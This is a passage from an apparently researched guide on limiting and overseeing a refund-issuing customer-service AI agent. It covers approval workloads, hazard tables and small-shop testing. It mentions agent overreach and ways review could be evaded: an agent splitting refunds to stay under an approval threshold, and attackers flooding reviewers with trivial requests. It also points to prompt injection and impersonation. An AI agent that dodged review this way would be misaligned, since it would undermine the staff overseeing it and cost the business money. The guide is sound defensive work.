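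The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made a request, and they then approved most of its requests. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, they had approved 133. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan also recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat weaker.

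Approving 4,000 refunds a month at 33 seconds each would take the coach company about 37 hours. Also approving 30,000 messages with account data would bring the total to more than 300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. An attacker could increase this workload by flooding reviewers with trivial requests, which MITRE lists as a form of chaff data.

The coach company should therefore use its limits to settle routine cases and require approval only when a decision needs judgement. It might require approval when total refunds on a booking exceed £100, which would also prevent the agent from splitting a refund to avoid review. If that produced 200 requests a month, reviewers could handle them in less than two hours. MITRE similarly advises matching human oversight to the consequences of the task. Isolating an agent can also reduce requests, but only if somebody has set the boundary correctly.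 *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in approval requests in Claude Code when commands could run without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off workspace.

Each request should state the result: "This would bring refunds on the booking to £180, and our records show that the coach ran." The company could also insert occasional false requests to measure how many its reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and flagging poor-quality approvals, but the company would have to find out whether these measures work for its own staff.

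### Cost and false completeness

Nobody has measured how long this version of the analysis would take. In the case studies by Rismani and colleagues, preparation ranged from one meeting and a published paper for the sepsis alarm to eight months of monthly meetings for the insulin program. The coach company has an advantage over these projects because it can ask its own staff and has only two commands to analyse. An agent with 50 tools would need far more work, so a company should begin with the commands that could cause the worst losses.

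A full table can also give false confidence, much like a fully coloured attack matrix. The coach company's table has eight rows because the team chose two commands and considered four types of error for each. It doesn't cover false travel advice, for instance, which could strand a customer even if the agent sent no account data and issued no refund. The company should keep a list next to the table of what it hasn't analysed.

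The analysis should also distinguish "none found" from "not checked". Hossain and colleagues' software similarly reports "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to classify an action as allowed or forbidden. A more direct check is to count the incidents and near misses that match no row in the analysis. If six of the first 20 match none, the analysis missed 30% of them, and the team should look for a pattern in those six.

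Using a language model to fill in the table would save time but could add to the false confidence. Tetteh and colleagues identify easily overlooked hazards in such tools, including model calls that nobody logged and tampered descriptions of the system that steer the analysis. The team should record which model suggested each entry and who checked it.

A small firm can use a shorter version. Suppose four people run a bicycle repair shop whose agent handles 500 conversations a month and can issue refunds. They could do the following in an afternoon or two, though this estimate is untested:

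- Write down the two or three worst losses and the commands that could cause them.
- For each command, consider how it could go wrong with an honest customer, and then how a thief could cause the same result. For the thief, read the ATLAS entries on prompt injection, impersonation and the use of an agent's tools.
- Set limits at the payment company and the email provider, and make sure that everyone knows how to switch the agent off.
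- Try 300 varied past emails, and ask somebody who didn't set up the agent to spend an hour trying to cheat it.
- Add a row after every incident or near miss that nobody had expected.

If the agent passes all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, or about five failures a month. If the payment company won't let the shop limit refunds, the agent can write the replies while one of the four issues the refunds.
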